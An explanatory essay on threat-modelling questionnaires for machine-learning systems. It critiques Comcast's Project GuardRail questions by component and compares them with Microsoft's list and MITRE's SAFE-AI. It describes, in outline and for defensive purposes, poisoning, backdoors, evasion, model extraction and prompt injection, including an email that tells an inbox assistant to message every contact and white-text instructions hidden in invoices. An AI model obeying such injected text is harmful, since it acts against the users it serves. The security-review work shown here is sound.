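# Threat-modelling questionnaires for machine-learning applications

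## Security reviews and what machine learning adds to them

Threat modelling means examining a system's design to find what could go wrong through attack or misuse, and deciding what to do about it. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) traces its structured forms back more than 25 years. Some organisations now apply it to machine-learning applications, meaning software that uses a model fitted to data where older software would use rules a programmer wrote. They use a questionnaire, in which the product team (the developers and data scientists who build the system) answers a fixed list of security questions and a reviewer reads the answers. Microsoft published such a list in 2019, and the American cable company Comcast has published a fuller one, Project GuardRail, which sorts its questions by the part of the system where a threat arises: data, model, output or infrastructure.

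A threat-modelling questionnaire for a machine-learning application has to cover what an ordinary security review would find, as well as attacks that are possible only because part of the system learned its behaviour from data.

### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions, which Shostack (2024) sets out and defends word by word in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. The first is "What are we working on?" Shostack prefers this to "What are we building?" because the second wording can lead a team to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change.

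Teams usually answer with a data-flow diagram, which sketches the main parts of a system and the data that passes between them as arrows. Take an email service with two machine-learning features: a spam filter that scores each incoming message, and an assistant, built on a language model, that summarises the inbox. Its diagram would have boxes for outside senders, the mail server, the filter, the assistant, a store of messages that users have reported as spam, and a nightly job that retrains the filter on that store. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for engineers, recommends labelling each arrow with the data type and transfer protocol. A dashed red line marks each trust boundary, a place where the level of trust changes, such as between the public internet and the company's own network. Callers who cross that boundary often have to prove who they are,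 and the system may have to treat their data as hostile until it has checked it.

The next question is "What can go wrong?" People can start with STRIDE, a mnemonic for six categories of threat, by checking whether each category applies to each element of the diagram.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the email service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A sender forges the address of the user's bank |
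| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An employee edits the store of reported messages |
| Repudiation | Doing something and denying it | An administrator deletes a mailbox, and no log exists to prove it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to the wrong people | One user's summary contains another user's mail |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading the system | A flood of huge attachments stalls the filter |
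| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | An ordinary user reaches the retraining controls |

Microsoft recommends STRIDE for novices, who might otherwise forget a whole category of threat, but warns that it can miss design flaws that people find only by thinking like an attacker. This means questioning the design's assumptions, such as that every logged-in user means well. Any fixed list, including a questionnaire, can miss the same kind of flaw.

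The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" A team can fix the problem, accept the risk, transfer it to somebody else, or remove its cause. Shostack gives the example of a company that collects pictures of identity documents at sign-up and never uses them again. It would do better to stop collecting them than to guard them. The last question is "Did we do a good job?" Answering it can mean anything from checking that a diagram exists to watching, over years, whether outside testers find fewer serious problems. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* uses "a good enough job" instead. Shostack sees the point of that wording for organisations just starting out, but thinks it draws attention away from the long run.

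### Attacks along the machine-learning pipeline

Developers of a machine-learning system collect data, train a model on it, deploy the model, and let people or other software use it. Different attacks arise at different stages. The standard vocabulary for them comes from NIST, the American standards agency. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants and controls.

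Data poisoning is the attack at the collection stage. The attacker adds or alters training samples to shape what the model learns. Researchers showed in 2008 that spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail could cause a filter to block legitimate messages. Around 2016, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails in several large campaigns to try to train its filter to let later malicious mail through. Models trained on the open web are also vulnerable because a published dataset may be only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. Routine monitoring usually catches crude poisoning because it lowers the model's overall accuracy, but can miss targeted poisoning, which changes the output for only a few chosen inputs.

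The characteristic danger during training is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. The first demonstration, in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so that the trained classifier gave any image with the patch the attacker's label. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's training data, because many teams start from a model that somebody else trained. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors persisted after the downstream user had trained the model further on clean data. Scanning a downloaded model file for malicious code is worth doing, but it won't find a backdoor in the model's numerical parameters.

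Once a model is in service, an attacker can leave it unchanged and alter an input so that the model misclassifies it, often in a way that a person would not notice. This is called evasion. Recent techniques usually need fewer than 1,000 queries and no inside knowledge, and simpler methods seem to be enough for real attackers. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred the images.

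Attackers can also use queries to steal a model, which is called model extraction. They use the model's answers to work out its parameters or, more realistically, to build a copy that performs about as well. The copy is often a step towards another goal. Researchers who wanted to get past the security company Proofpoint's email protection first trained a shadow model of it, then used what they learned from the copy against the real system.

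Other attacks use the finished model to learn about its training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it trains on, so in the simplest version the attacker guesses that a record was in the set if the model's error on it is below its average error on the training examples. If the model was trained on data from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Generative models also allow a more direct attack, training-data extraction, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a text and the model completes it with memorized text, sometimes including a real person's phone number.

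Prompt injection affects language models during the last stage, use. A language model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's text through the same channel, so text that should be treated as data can act as a command. The user types the command in a direct injection, while in an indirect one a third party plants it in something the model will read later. For example, a stranger could send our email service a message that instructs the assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the address book. The victim would be the user who only asked for a summary. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, but programmers have a dependable way to keep database commands separate from data. For language models, the NIST taxonomy, as of March 2025, describes partial defences and suggests designing the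 rest of the system as if the model will produce malicious output when malicious people interact with it.

Few teams face all of this at once. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes teams that train their own language model, teams that run one they downloaded, and teams that call someone else's over the internet. A team that calls someone else's model has little say over the training data, but every call discloses information to the provider.

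### What each kind of specialist misses

Suppose a reviewer who knows only ordinary software gets the diagram of the email service. To check for tampering with the store of reported messages, she looks at who has permission to write to it and finds nothing wrong. But the people who attacked Gmail didn't need that permission, because the service automatically added the email they sent to its training data. She would also miss model extraction and membership inference, because each query can come from a valid account over an encrypted connection and get the answer the designers intended, without breaking any access rule.

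There is some evidence that security staff make this mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), a study of 28 organisations, reports that many security analysts expected the algorithms in common libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be already secure against this sort of manipulation. The study predates the spread of chatbots, and awareness has probably improved since. Still, the expectation is natural for anyone used to cryptography, where good algorithms come with proofs of security under stated conditions. Widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs.

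Data scientists tend to judge a model by its average performance on test data from the same source as the training data. That average doesn't show how the model handles inputs chosen by an attacker, and a backdoored model will pass as long as the test data lacks the trigger. In the fifteen interviews behind *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), practitioners often had something in their pipeline that would work as a defence, but they thought of it as quality control. One of them added inputs the model was unsure about to the data used to train a second version. This is sensible engineering, but it would also let anyone who can submit confusing inputs influence the training set. Data scientists may also never have had reason to worry about ordinary security weaknesses around the model, such as a storage bucket open to the whole company or an administration page without a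 login.

The case for a questionnaire is that it gives each specialist the questions the other would have raised, but whether it does so in practice has to be tested.

### How a questionnaire differs from other reviews

The usual alternative to a questionnaire is a workshop. *Privacy Shift Left*, a set of Comcast slides by Tan and Garg, describes threat modelling as drawing the data-flow diagram, analysing it, holding a workshop and then remedying the threats. Microsoft advises setting aside at least two hours for the meeting, the first of which is usually spent agreeing on how the system works. People in a room can follow up a surprising answer on the spot, but bringing them together takes a lot of staff time, and they are unlikely to discuss model extraction if none of them has heard of it. With a questionnaire, every team answers the same questions without a meeting, and the security staff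 can compare answers across systems. But topics missing from the questionnaire come up only if the reviewer thinks of them.

A scanning tool automatically applies rules to code, configuration or a formal description of the design. Tan and Garg compared six threat-modelling tools with Comcast's existing method on five criteria, scoring each tool −1, 0 or 1 on each. Threagile scored highest, with a total of 4, and they wrote a rule for it that flags any data store that lacks encryption or receives data without authentication or authorisation. Such a rule gives the same result every time, but it checks only what someone put into the description. The reported-spam store could pass this rule and still take in poisoned mail every night.

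In a penetration test, hired specialists attack the running system. They can prove that a weakness is exploitable, which a written answer to a questionnaire cannot do. But they can only start once the system runs, and by then changing the design costs more.

Companies often send security questionnaires to their suppliers. Kohnfelder and Shostack call these expensive and, from personal experience, unsatisfying to both sides. Their criticism applies only partly to internal questionnaires, because a product team and its reviewer work for the same company, whereas a supplier wants the sale and its customer cannot see the design. But a product team with a launch date has some of the same motives as a supplier.

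### Threats, requirements, controls and questions

Published lists mix several kinds of item that serve different purposes, though readers can easily count them as equivalent. Model extraction in the spam filter illustrates the difference.

A threat is a description of how something could go wrong. Microsoft wants it to state who attacks, what has to be true beforehand, what the attacker does and what follows. For example: "A competitor with a paid account submits a large number of messages, trains a copy of the filter on the scores, and uses the copy to design spam that gets through." A requirement states what must hold regardless of the attacker's method: "No customer can obtain enough scores to train a useful copy." A control is a measure intended to meet the requirement, such as a daily limit on queries per account. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), a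 project that adapts the agency's general catalogue of controls to AI, covers controls of this kind. A question is a request for information about the system: "How many scores can one customer obtain in a day, and who would notice an unusual number?"

Turning a control or a threat into a question loses something. If the question is about the control ("Do you limit queries per account?"), a team can truthfully answer yes and still fail the requirement, because a competitor could open forty accounts. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers with motivation and resources can get around query limits. If the question is about the threat ("Could somebody copy your model?"), the team has to do the security analysis itself, which it may not know how to do. Shostack + Friends Blog criticises AI guidance that sets readers tasks they cannot complete, such as estimating the likelihood of an attack.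 The best questions ask for a fact that the product team knows and the reviewer can interpret.

### What could count as evidence

Coverage, the share of relevant threats that at least one question would bring up, is therefore a more useful measure of a list's quality than the number of questions, which is a weak indicator. Several kinds of evidence can help assess coverage.

The published documents show what a list of questions contains and how its makers meant people to use it, but not whether teams answer carefully or whether anyone acts on the answers. Reviews by outside experts can expose gaps and unclear wording, but they are limited by what experts know at the time. Nobody reviewing a list in 2019 would have asked for a question on prompt injection, a term that came into use in 2022. Interviews and surveys reveal what practitioners know and what they say they do, so they are useful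 for finding out which questions a team would struggle to answer, but they are weaker evidence of what practitioners actually do.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a questionnaire by giving it to some people but not others and counting the threats each group finds, though the task is artificial. Another method is to take a real attack and check whether any question would have led a reviewer to it, but hindsight makes the match look easier than it would have been. There are also fewer real attacks to study than one would like. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that security incidents specific to machine learning were less common than ordinary ones.

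The most direct test would follow Shostack's long-run reading of the fourth question. A company would compare systems that went through the questionnaire with similar systems that did not, counting the serious flaws that penetration testers and attackers later found in each group. This would require years of records and a company willing to share them.

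## What the questions ask about data, model, output and infrastructure

Without such records, the first evidence to examine is the wording of the questions. Comcast's *ProjectGuardRail* repository keeps the questions required for every machine-learning application in a file called *Baseline*. At the start of 2025, the file had 28 questions, plus one for generative AI, for the development team or its machine-learning engineer to answer. The repository was updated again in August 2025, so some wording may have changed.

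Comcast's *Project GuardRail* (2023) defines data as "all input information to the model that it trains on" and the model as the application's source code. The output, which Comcast calls the artefact, includes predictions. The system or infrastructure is the architecture that supports the model, such as hardware.

Comcast files each question under the component to which its threat applies, but a threat can apply to more than one component. If an attacker adds false examples to the training data so that a spam filter blocks a bank's mail, the threat applies both to the data, where the attacker gets in, and to the output, where it harms the bank's customers. The definitions don't settle which component to use, and Comcast didn't always choose the same way.

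### Data

Nine of the 28 questions are about data, and most of them could help against poisoning. One of the simplest is "Is the entire dataset developed within the organization?" If the answer is no, the team has to document where the data came from and whether its owner restricts its use. Because an outsider could poison the data, a good answer lists each source, the version the team downloaded, and a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file).

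The team behind the email service with its spam filter and inbox assistant could in good faith answer yes to Comcast's question about where the data came from, because the company collected every reported message on its own servers. But strangers wrote those messages, and users supplied the labels by pressing a button. The corresponding question in Microsoft's 2019 list, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, is harder to answer wrongly: "Who can contribute to the data sets you're training from?" Microsoft also asks how the team would attack its own data sources if it wanted to harm a competitor. Next to the questions, it prints the related threats and some example attacks, one of which is forcing harmless email into the spam class. Comcast's file doesn't pair questions with threats, so a data scientist who has never heard of poisoning could easily think its question about where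 the data came from is about copyright, especially as the one before it is.

The question "Is there a recovery plan in case training data is contaminated?" covers what happens after a poisoning attack succeeds. Comcast's ideal is a process for recovering the data and retraining a model that has stopped behaving as intended, though targeted poisoning may never trigger that process. The team must also say whether it can restore the training set from a second location. A useful answer gives the dates of the saved copies, how long the company keeps them, how long retraining takes and who can order it. Nightly backups alone may not be enough, because each copy includes any poisoned mail that arrived that day. If the company deletes copies after thirty days and the attack began three months ago, no clean copy is left.

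The strongest defence against poisoning in this part of the list appears under the question "Is the training data to the model verified for completeness?" Comcast's explanation of the question starts with missing values and how to fill them. It later adds that somebody must review changes before they go into the training data, so that nobody can insert malicious values. A team that answers "yes, we replace missing values with the median" has answered the question as worded, but the reviewer still doesn't know whether anyone looks at incoming records. It would be better for the team to describe separately how it handles missing values and how it reviews changes, and to say what happens to a new record that fails the check.

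Comcast also wants teams to test every feature (input variable) for "data leakage". Data scientists use this term for a training variable that reveals the answer but won't be available when the model is in use, such as a field in a spam filter's training data recording that the user later moved the message to the spam folder. Security engineers use it for information that reaches the wrong people. Comcast explains it as a requirement that the training data contain nothing the prediction doesn't need, which doesn't exactly match either meaning. Meeting that requirement would leave less for an attacker to recover through membership inference or training-data extraction. But a team that answers only "yes" could mean any of the three, and the reviewer would learn much more from a list of the variables with a reason for each.

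### Model

The model has the longest list, with eleven questions. Although Comcast defines the model as source code, most of the questions are about how the trained model behaves, and only a few are about code.

One of these questions is whether the team has tested what someone "without access to the source code" could learn about the training data or the algorithm. This covers model extraction, membership inference and training-data extraction, which need different tests. To test for model extraction, the team would train a copy on the filter's answers and measure how often the copy agrees with the original. To test for membership inference, it would measure how much better than chance a tester could tell records that were in the training set from records that weren't. The reviewer needs to know which test the team ran, how many queries the tester could make, and whether the system returned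 scores or only labels. "Yes, our repository is private" doesn't answer the question, which already assumes that the attacker can't see the source code.

"Did you test if the training data can be mislabeled without notifying the team?" is about label flipping, a form of poisoning in which the attacker changes only the labels of training examples. It's one of the better questions on the list because it calls for a test that takes little effort. A colleague relabels a hundred messages to see whether anyone on the team notices. The answer should give the test's date and result. A statement that only three employees can edit labels is a much weaker answer, because every user of the email service with a report button can create a label. This is also a data question by Comcast's definitions, but it's in the model group.

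The code questions include "Are all third-party supply chain dependencies in code documented for security?" Comcast's examples are outside packages, online data repositories and code snippets. An attacker who has taken over one of those packages can run malicious code inside the application. The question could also help against backdoored models, but only if it is read generously, since a pre-trained model is mainly a file of numbers and not a dependency "in code". A team could list every package, all of them up to date, and leave out the language model that its assistant runs on. A full answer would include the model's publisher and version, and any tests of its behaviour, since scanning the file isn't enough.

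Evasion gets the least clear treatment. Comcast asks whether the team has checked that nobody can modify the model "to prevent legitimate users from accessing", presumably meaning the service. The explanation underneath, however, describes an attacker who modifies a query rather than the model, causing the model to misclassify legitimate users' systems and lock them out. Lockouts do happen, but attackers who use evasion more often want to get something harmful through. None of the baseline questions deals directly with that, though teams whose systems interact with users have to answer further questions. A useful answer would cover both kinds of error and how hard the testers tried to cause each. Otherwise, a team could report that it had tested for lockouts and found none, even if anybody could get a phishing page past its detector by cropping an image.

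### Output

One of the four output questions is among the most useful on the list: "Have you tested if the model output shows information beyond its intended goal/scope?" To answer it, a team must first decide what the intended scope is. For the assistant, the scope might be facts from the current user's inbox. The tester then tries to extract anything else, such as another user's mail, the developer's instructions or memorized training text. The filter's scope is narrower, perhaps just "spam" or "not spam", so a score with six decimal places goes beyond it, and precise scores help anyone training a copy. If staff merely read two hundred summaries and found them all on topic, that would be a weak answer, because they weren't trying to extract anything.

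The question "Can the model output carry any sensitive information about a person?" concerns disclosure to people who should not see the output. Comcast counts inferences, such as shopping preferences, as well as direct identifiers, so a team that strips out names and phone numbers might still be wrong to answer no. For example, a summary that mentions two appointments at a cancer clinic contains no name, but anyone who sees it on the owner's phone learns something private. Comcast also asks whether people can save the output outside the application and who has access to it. For the assistant, a careful team would trace each summary to the phone's lock screen and the developers' debugging log, and say who can read each copy.

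Comcast also asks for a process that lets a human correct wrong output, which limits the damage from any attack that gets through. The "not spam" button is one such process, but if the filter trains on those clicks, an attacker can use the button to poison it. The reviewer needs to know who decides that an output was wrong, how soon the correction takes effect, and whether it goes back into the training data.

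The remaining output question is whether the team has documented the consequences of failure, which Comcast divides into no output, wrong output and problematic output such as abusive language. If an attacker overloads the filter until it stops responding, the mail server can either hold all incoming mail or deliver it unfiltered. If it delivers the mail, the attacker has got past the filter without having to fool it. An answer such as "Users see an error message" would leave out which of the two the server does.

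### Infrastructure

Only one of the four infrastructure questions is clearly about infrastructure: "Does your application use separate hardware to support the AI/ML system?" A team that answers yes must also say whether it has tested what an attacker could observe about the model, and whether anyone has penetration-tested the hardware. The concern is a side-channel attack, in which the attacker learns from the time a computation takes, the power it uses or the traces it leaves in memory. Running time, for example, can reveal a model's approximate size.

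A good answer covers who else can run programs on the machine and what they could measure. It might also mention confidential computing, which protects data by processing it inside a sealed part of the hardware that can prove to outsiders what it is running. Anthropic has sketched a design that would protect both the user's data and the model this way.

A team that rents part of a shared cloud processor can truthfully answer that it has no separate hardware, and the question ends there. But another customer's program on the same chip may be able to observe more than an outsider could observe of a dedicated machine.

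The other three questions seem to be here because they didn't fit anywhere else. "Are there resources to maintain the model source code?" is meant to catch known flaws that nobody fixes. A yes could mean two named engineers with time set aside, or a team that will break up after the launch. Comcast defines the model as source code, so by its own definition this would be a model question.

Comcast also asks whether a team within the organisation created or modified any part of the application, and if so whether the licence and attribution are in order. The stated reason is that someone might use the application to create a proxy model, a copy like the one researchers trained of Proofpoint's email protection. A licence might settle a dispute between two departments, but it would do little to stop an outsider with a paid account from copying the model. To help with security, the answer would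 need to cover who can reuse the parts and whether reuse gives them access to the model's scores. The last question covers local laws in multinational deployments, which affect where data may go but don't correspond to any particular attack.

Comcast gives teams the questionnaire after the usual security review, so the infrastructure list can be short because reviewers have already dealt with most of the questions about networks, logins and storage. *Project GuardRail*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes the same arrangement. An organisation that copies the list without the earlier review could miss problems such as an open storage bucket, which none of the four questions covers.

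### Parts that fit no definition

The best way to test a sorting rule is to apply it to things its makers may not have considered, and modern machine-learning systems contain several.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. RAND argues that anyone who obtains an advanced model's weights gets direct access to the most valuable part of the company's work and can abuse it with almost no restraint. Yet weights fit none of Comcast's definitions. Training produces them, so they aren't training data, and they aren't source code or predictions. The disk that holds them is infrastructure, but it may also hold the training data. Engineers often call a trained model file an artefact, which is Comcast's word for output.

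Most teams would probably ignore the definition and treat the weights as part of the model. Comcast's question about who can change the model, and whether the system logs those changes, would then cover tampering with the weights. It wouldn't cover theft, because copying the weights doesn't change them. The baseline set has no question about who can read or copy the weights.

A user's prompt to the assistant is an input, but the model isn't training on it, so by Comcast's definition it isn't data. If the company later saves the prompt and trains on it, it becomes data. The question for generative AI, which is in the model group, covers wrong automatic decisions after an incorrect prompt, but only "when it self learns". A team whose assistant never learns from its users could reasonably write "not applicable", although its assistant is just as open to prompt injection as one that does learn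 from them.

Retrieved documents have the same difficulty. A retrieval system searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's request and adds them to the prompt. Suppose two teams build assistants from the same public help pages. One trains its model on the pages and has to answer nine data questions about them. The other retrieves the pages when a user asks something, and has no training data of its own to report. An outsider who can edit the pages can influence both assistants, and will probably influence the second sooner, because the edits can take effect without retraining.

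A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a language model, fits somewhat better. If a programmer wrote it into the application's code, it counts as source code and belongs under model. But many companies keep it in a database so that staff can edit it without a new release, and then it isn't source code.

Tools, the functions that a language model can call, have the opposite problem because they fit into too many categories. If the assistant can send email, the program that sends it is source code, the account it uses is infrastructure, and the model's request to send a message is output. A team could answer questions on all three without considering whether an assistant that reads email from strangers should be able to send email at all.

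These are significant parts of current systems. In separate guidance, Microsoft lists the integrity of instructions, prompts and contextual data, and of an agent's actions and their downstream effects, among the assets that a threat model for AI should protect. Comcast's definitions work well for a classifier that a team trains on its own data and runs on its own machines, but less well for a language model that takes in other people's text and acts on it.

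### A threat that crosses components

Even when each part of the application is assigned to one component, an attack can pass through several components. Suppose a fraudster wants the spam filter to block one supplier's invoices. He opens a few hundred accounts, sends them messages that imitate the invoices, and reports every message as spam. The reports go into the data store as training labels, and that night the retraining job uses them to produce new weights. By morning the filter is sending the real invoices to spam folders. Customers who never saw them may believe the fraudster when he writes that a payment is overdue and that the supplier has a new bank account.

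Each person who filled in the questionnaire could have given good answers. The data engineer would say that the company collected the dataset itself, that no values are missing, and that backups exist. The model's maintainer would report that accuracy on test mail hasn't changed, and the change log would show the usual authorised retraining at two in the morning. For output, users have a button for correcting mistakes. The infrastructure staff would correctly report that nobody had broken in.

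The attack still works even though all of these answers are true. It starts in the data and does its harm in the output, and nobody was responsible for the connection between the two. Answering the question about mislabelled training data could have exposed the attack, but only if the person answering thinks of users as people who supply labels. Comcast put that question in the model group, so it might go to someone who has never seen how the labels arrive.

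A reviewer with the data-flow diagram next to the answers would have a better chance of working out who outside the company can change what the model learns, and whose mail would be filtered less well as a result. She could follow the arrows from users to the store, through the retraining job to the filter, and on to the inbox.

### Two other ways to divide a system

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) propose a different four-way split in *SAFE-AI*, a framework for people who assess the security of government systems. They work for MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques. Their elements are the environment (infrastructure, network, computing and storage), the AI platform (application software, AI software and the operating system), the AI model, and AI data. Output is not a separate element.

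The more important difference is that SAFE-AI is a grid, with a row for each threat and a column for each element. The cells list controls from NIST's general catalogue, and a threat can have controls in several columns. For data poisoning, Kressel and colleagues list controls under the environment, the model and the data, including protection of data in transit and validation of inputs. For model exposure, which covers direct theft and copying, they list controls in all four columns. They also give assessors interview questions and expected answers, so that an assessor who doesn't know much about AI has something to compare replies with.

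SAFE-AI handles some of the awkward parts better than GuardRail, but not all of them.

| Part of the system | GuardRail | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No definition fits; most teams would say model | AI model |
| User's prompt | No definition fits unless the model trains on it | No definition fits, but direct prompt injection has controls under environment and platform |
| Retrieved document | No definition fits | No definition fits, but indirect prompt injection has controls under platform |
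| System prompt | Model, if it is in the source code | Platform, as part of the application software |
| Tool the model can call | Divided between model, output and infrastructure | Excessive agency has controls under environment, platform and model |

Kressel and colleagues define AI data as data for training and tuning, so their definition, like Comcast's, excludes retrieved documents. They call their four elements comprehensive, meaning that every risk must be addressed in at least one of them. The controls for indirect prompt injection meet that standard because they are all in the platform column. But the malicious text may come from a website or some other collection of documents, and someone who looks only at the data column will find no control for it. Kressel and colleagues admit that controls have limited effect when an attacker can inject prompts from any source the company doesn't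 control.

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies machine-learning security, went into much finer detail. Its *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, from January 2020, divides a generic system into nine components and lists 78 specific risks across them. It also picks out the top ten risks and adds ten for the system as a whole.

Adam Shostack reviewed this analysis in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. His main objection is that it mixes different kinds of risk. Some are things an attacker could do, such as manipulating how text is encoded. Others are things that could go wrong, such as storage, or the consequences, such as legal trouble. He also found that risks overlap. For raw data, the institute lists confidentiality and storage separately, although he would expect the storage risk to include confidentiality. Some risks,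 such as tampering with inputs, appear repeatedly under different components.

He doesn't think this is easy to fix. He expects that if the institute had also analysed the flows of data between components, there would have been less overlap but more repetition. He calls these problems challenges, not fatal flaws, and says one could test how well the document works for its intended readers. He guesses that specialists in machine-learning security would find it easier to use than ordinary security staff or machine-learning engineers would. He concludes that the document is more useful as an analysis than as a tool for carrying out an analysis.

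Much of this criticism applies to GuardRail too. Its baseline set includes an attack (mislabelling the training data), a safeguard (a recovery plan), a legal condition (permission to use a dataset) and a staffing matter (people to maintain the code). Comcast calls these items threats in one place and requirements in another. This makes the answers hard to compare. A "no" might mean a missing copyright permission, which needs a lawyer, or a model that anybody can poison, which needs a redesign. Kressel and colleagues avoid some of this problem by leaving out fairness and explainability, which they say aren't directly matters of security. Comcast includes explainability, meaning documentation of the model's purpose, method and accuracy. This could help a reviewer understand the answers, but it doesn't defend against any particular threat.

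### What sorting by component is good for

Sorting the questions by component is useful because it suggests who should answer them. A data engineer is more likely than a web developer to know whether anyone reviews new training records, while the web developer is more likely to know where the application saves its summaries. Comcast gives the whole list to the development team or its machine-learning engineer, but a team that wants to divide the list can start from the headings if it moves the misplaced questions.

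Sorting also makes some gaps easier to see. The infrastructure group has only one question about hardware, so a reader can ask whether the ordinary security review covers the rest. A grid makes gaps even clearer. In SAFE-AI, the controls against evasion are all in the platform column, and none are under the model or the data. This looks like an omission, because training the model on adversarial examples is a common defence. A reader might miss it in a plain list of controls.

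But this works only for things that have a heading. Comcast's list has no group for questions about retrieved documents, so their absence doesn't leave a visible gap. Counting the questions under each component also doesn't show whether anyone has examined the path from one component to another, which the fraudster used.

Comcast could easily fix some of this by defining data as anything the model takes in, during training or use, and by including the weights in its definition of the model. Threats that cross components are harder to handle, because listing the same question under every component it touches would create the repetition that Shostack complained about. A simpler fix would be to label each question with both the component where the attacker gets in and the component where the harm appears. The question about mislabelled training data would then have the labels "data" and "output",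 and the people responsible for each would have to answer it together.

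## How baseline and add-on sets are layered

Comcast layers the questions in Project GuardRail so that they reach the teams that need them. According to the project's README, every machine-learning application must meet the 28 baseline requirements. An application that is "continuously learning" must meet 6 more, and one that "EITHER trains on user data OR interacts with users" must meet another 19. The answer to a yes-or-no question about the system, called a gating question, determines whether each add-on set applies.

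The number of questions a team receives, leaving generative AI aside, is therefore

N = 28 + 6L + 19U

where L is 1 if the application learns continuously and 0 if it doesn't, and U is 1 if the application trains on user data, interacts with users, or does both.

Comcast also has four questions for generative AI, grouped separately within the three sets. One is in the baseline set, so the other three must be in the continuous-learning and user add-on sets, though the README doesn't give the split. A generative application gets the one in the baseline set plus any in the add-on sets that apply to it. Only a generative application that meets the conditions for both add-on sets gets all 57 questions.

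| System | Learns continuously | User data or users | Generative | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that sets fan speeds in a data centre, trained once on temperature readings | No | No | No | 28 |
| The same model, retrained every week | Yes | No | No | 34 |
| An app feature that identifies a customer's router from a photograph, trained once | No | Yes | No | 47 |
| The spam filter, retrained every night on users' reports | Yes | Yes | No | 53 |
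| The inbox assistant, which doesn't learn from its users | No | Yes | Yes | 48 to 51 |
| The whole email service, reviewed as one application | Yes | Yes | Yes | 57 |

Reviewing the email service as one application takes at least 44 fewer answers than reviewing the filter and the assistant separately. But each answer then has to cover two very different models, and the person writing it will probably be thinking of only one. The *AI Security Overview*, part of the free guidance from the software-security organisation OWASP, recommends recording responsibilities for each component, since one product often combines a rented model with others that the company runs or trains itself. It makes sense to record gating answers for each component too.

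Comcast seems to have considered giving generative AI its own category. A passage hidden from ordinary readers in the README's underlying text, which is copied on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, lists four categories: baseline, continuous learning, user-interacting and generative AI. The generative questions are instead placed inside the other sets, which spares a team those that don't fit its system. But a team that wrongly skips an add-on set also misses any generative questions in it.

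### Why each condition changes the threats

Continuous learning gives an attacker more chances to poison the model. If the team trained the fan controller only once, in March, false temperature readings sent in April can't change what it learned. But with weekly retraining, an attacker who fails in April can watch how the model responded and try again a week later. Tests from before the launch also become less useful, because the model they tested is no longer running. Someone has to check each new version, and the team has to know who that is and whether the team can go back to an old version.

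Interaction with users lets an attacker choose the model's inputs and, usually, see its outputs. This makes evasion, model extraction and membership inference through queries easier, and a user of a language model can try direct prompt injection. Removing the text box wouldn't necessarily help, because Microsoft points out that models that interpret images and audio can also confuse content with instructions. It also warns that models perform unevenly across languages, dialects and cultural contexts, which makes failures harder to predict even when nobody is attacking.

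Training on user data puts information about people, or supplied by them, into the model. An attacker might recover some of it even if the company never makes the model public, because an employee or business partner may be able to query it.

### What the "or" combines

Comcast's rule gives the same 19 questions to teams with different kinds of applications. One team might run a support chatbot on a bought language model, where the company did no training but anyone can type whatever they like into the chat. Another might run a model that predicts which customers will cancel their contracts. The company trained that model on five years of billing records, and customers never interact with it; it sends a list of scores to the marketing department once a month.

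The chatbot team mainly needs to worry about what users type and what the chatbot reveals or does in response. The team with the billing records needs to worry about whether the model reveals facts about individual customers, and who inside the company can query it. Each team will have to work out which of the other's concerns are irrelevant to it. Microsoft's 2019 list has a separate question for one condition that affects which concerns apply, "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?", and a follow-up about how the team validates and cleans that content.

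"User data" can also mean either data about users or data from users. Billing records are about users, so they are sensitive, but the company creates them, which makes them fairly hard for a customer to poison. Photographs of potholes that residents send to a city council come from users. They may contain nothing private, but anybody with a phone can submit many fakes. If the gating question only mentions "user data", both teams will answer yes, and the reviewer won't know whether the problem is privacy or poisoning.

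Still, there is a decent case for joining the two conditions with "or". A team whose chatbot also trains on old conversations meets both, so it has two chances to open the set. If it had a 10% chance of missing each condition, and the mistakes were independent, it would miss the set only 1% of the time. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since somebody with too narrow an idea of a "user" would probably make both. But splitting the set in two would create another gate for people to get wrong. An easier improvement would be to keep the 19 questions together and ask the team three separate questions first: whether it trains on data about people, whether it trains on data that people outside the team supplied, and whether anyone outside the team can query the model. A yes to any of them would open the set, and the reviewer would know which parts to read most closely.

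The bigger problem is systems that meet neither condition as a team would normally read it. Suppose an accounts department uses a language model to read suppliers' invoices and enter the amounts into a payment system. It bought the model ready-made, and its staff never talk to it. The suppliers aren't users in the ordinary sense, so the team could honestly answer no and get 29 questions. Yet every supplier can choose text that the model will read, including instructions in white letters on a white page. A better gating question than "Does it interact with users?" would be "Can anyone outside the team choose something that the model reads?"

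### The cost of a mistaken "no"

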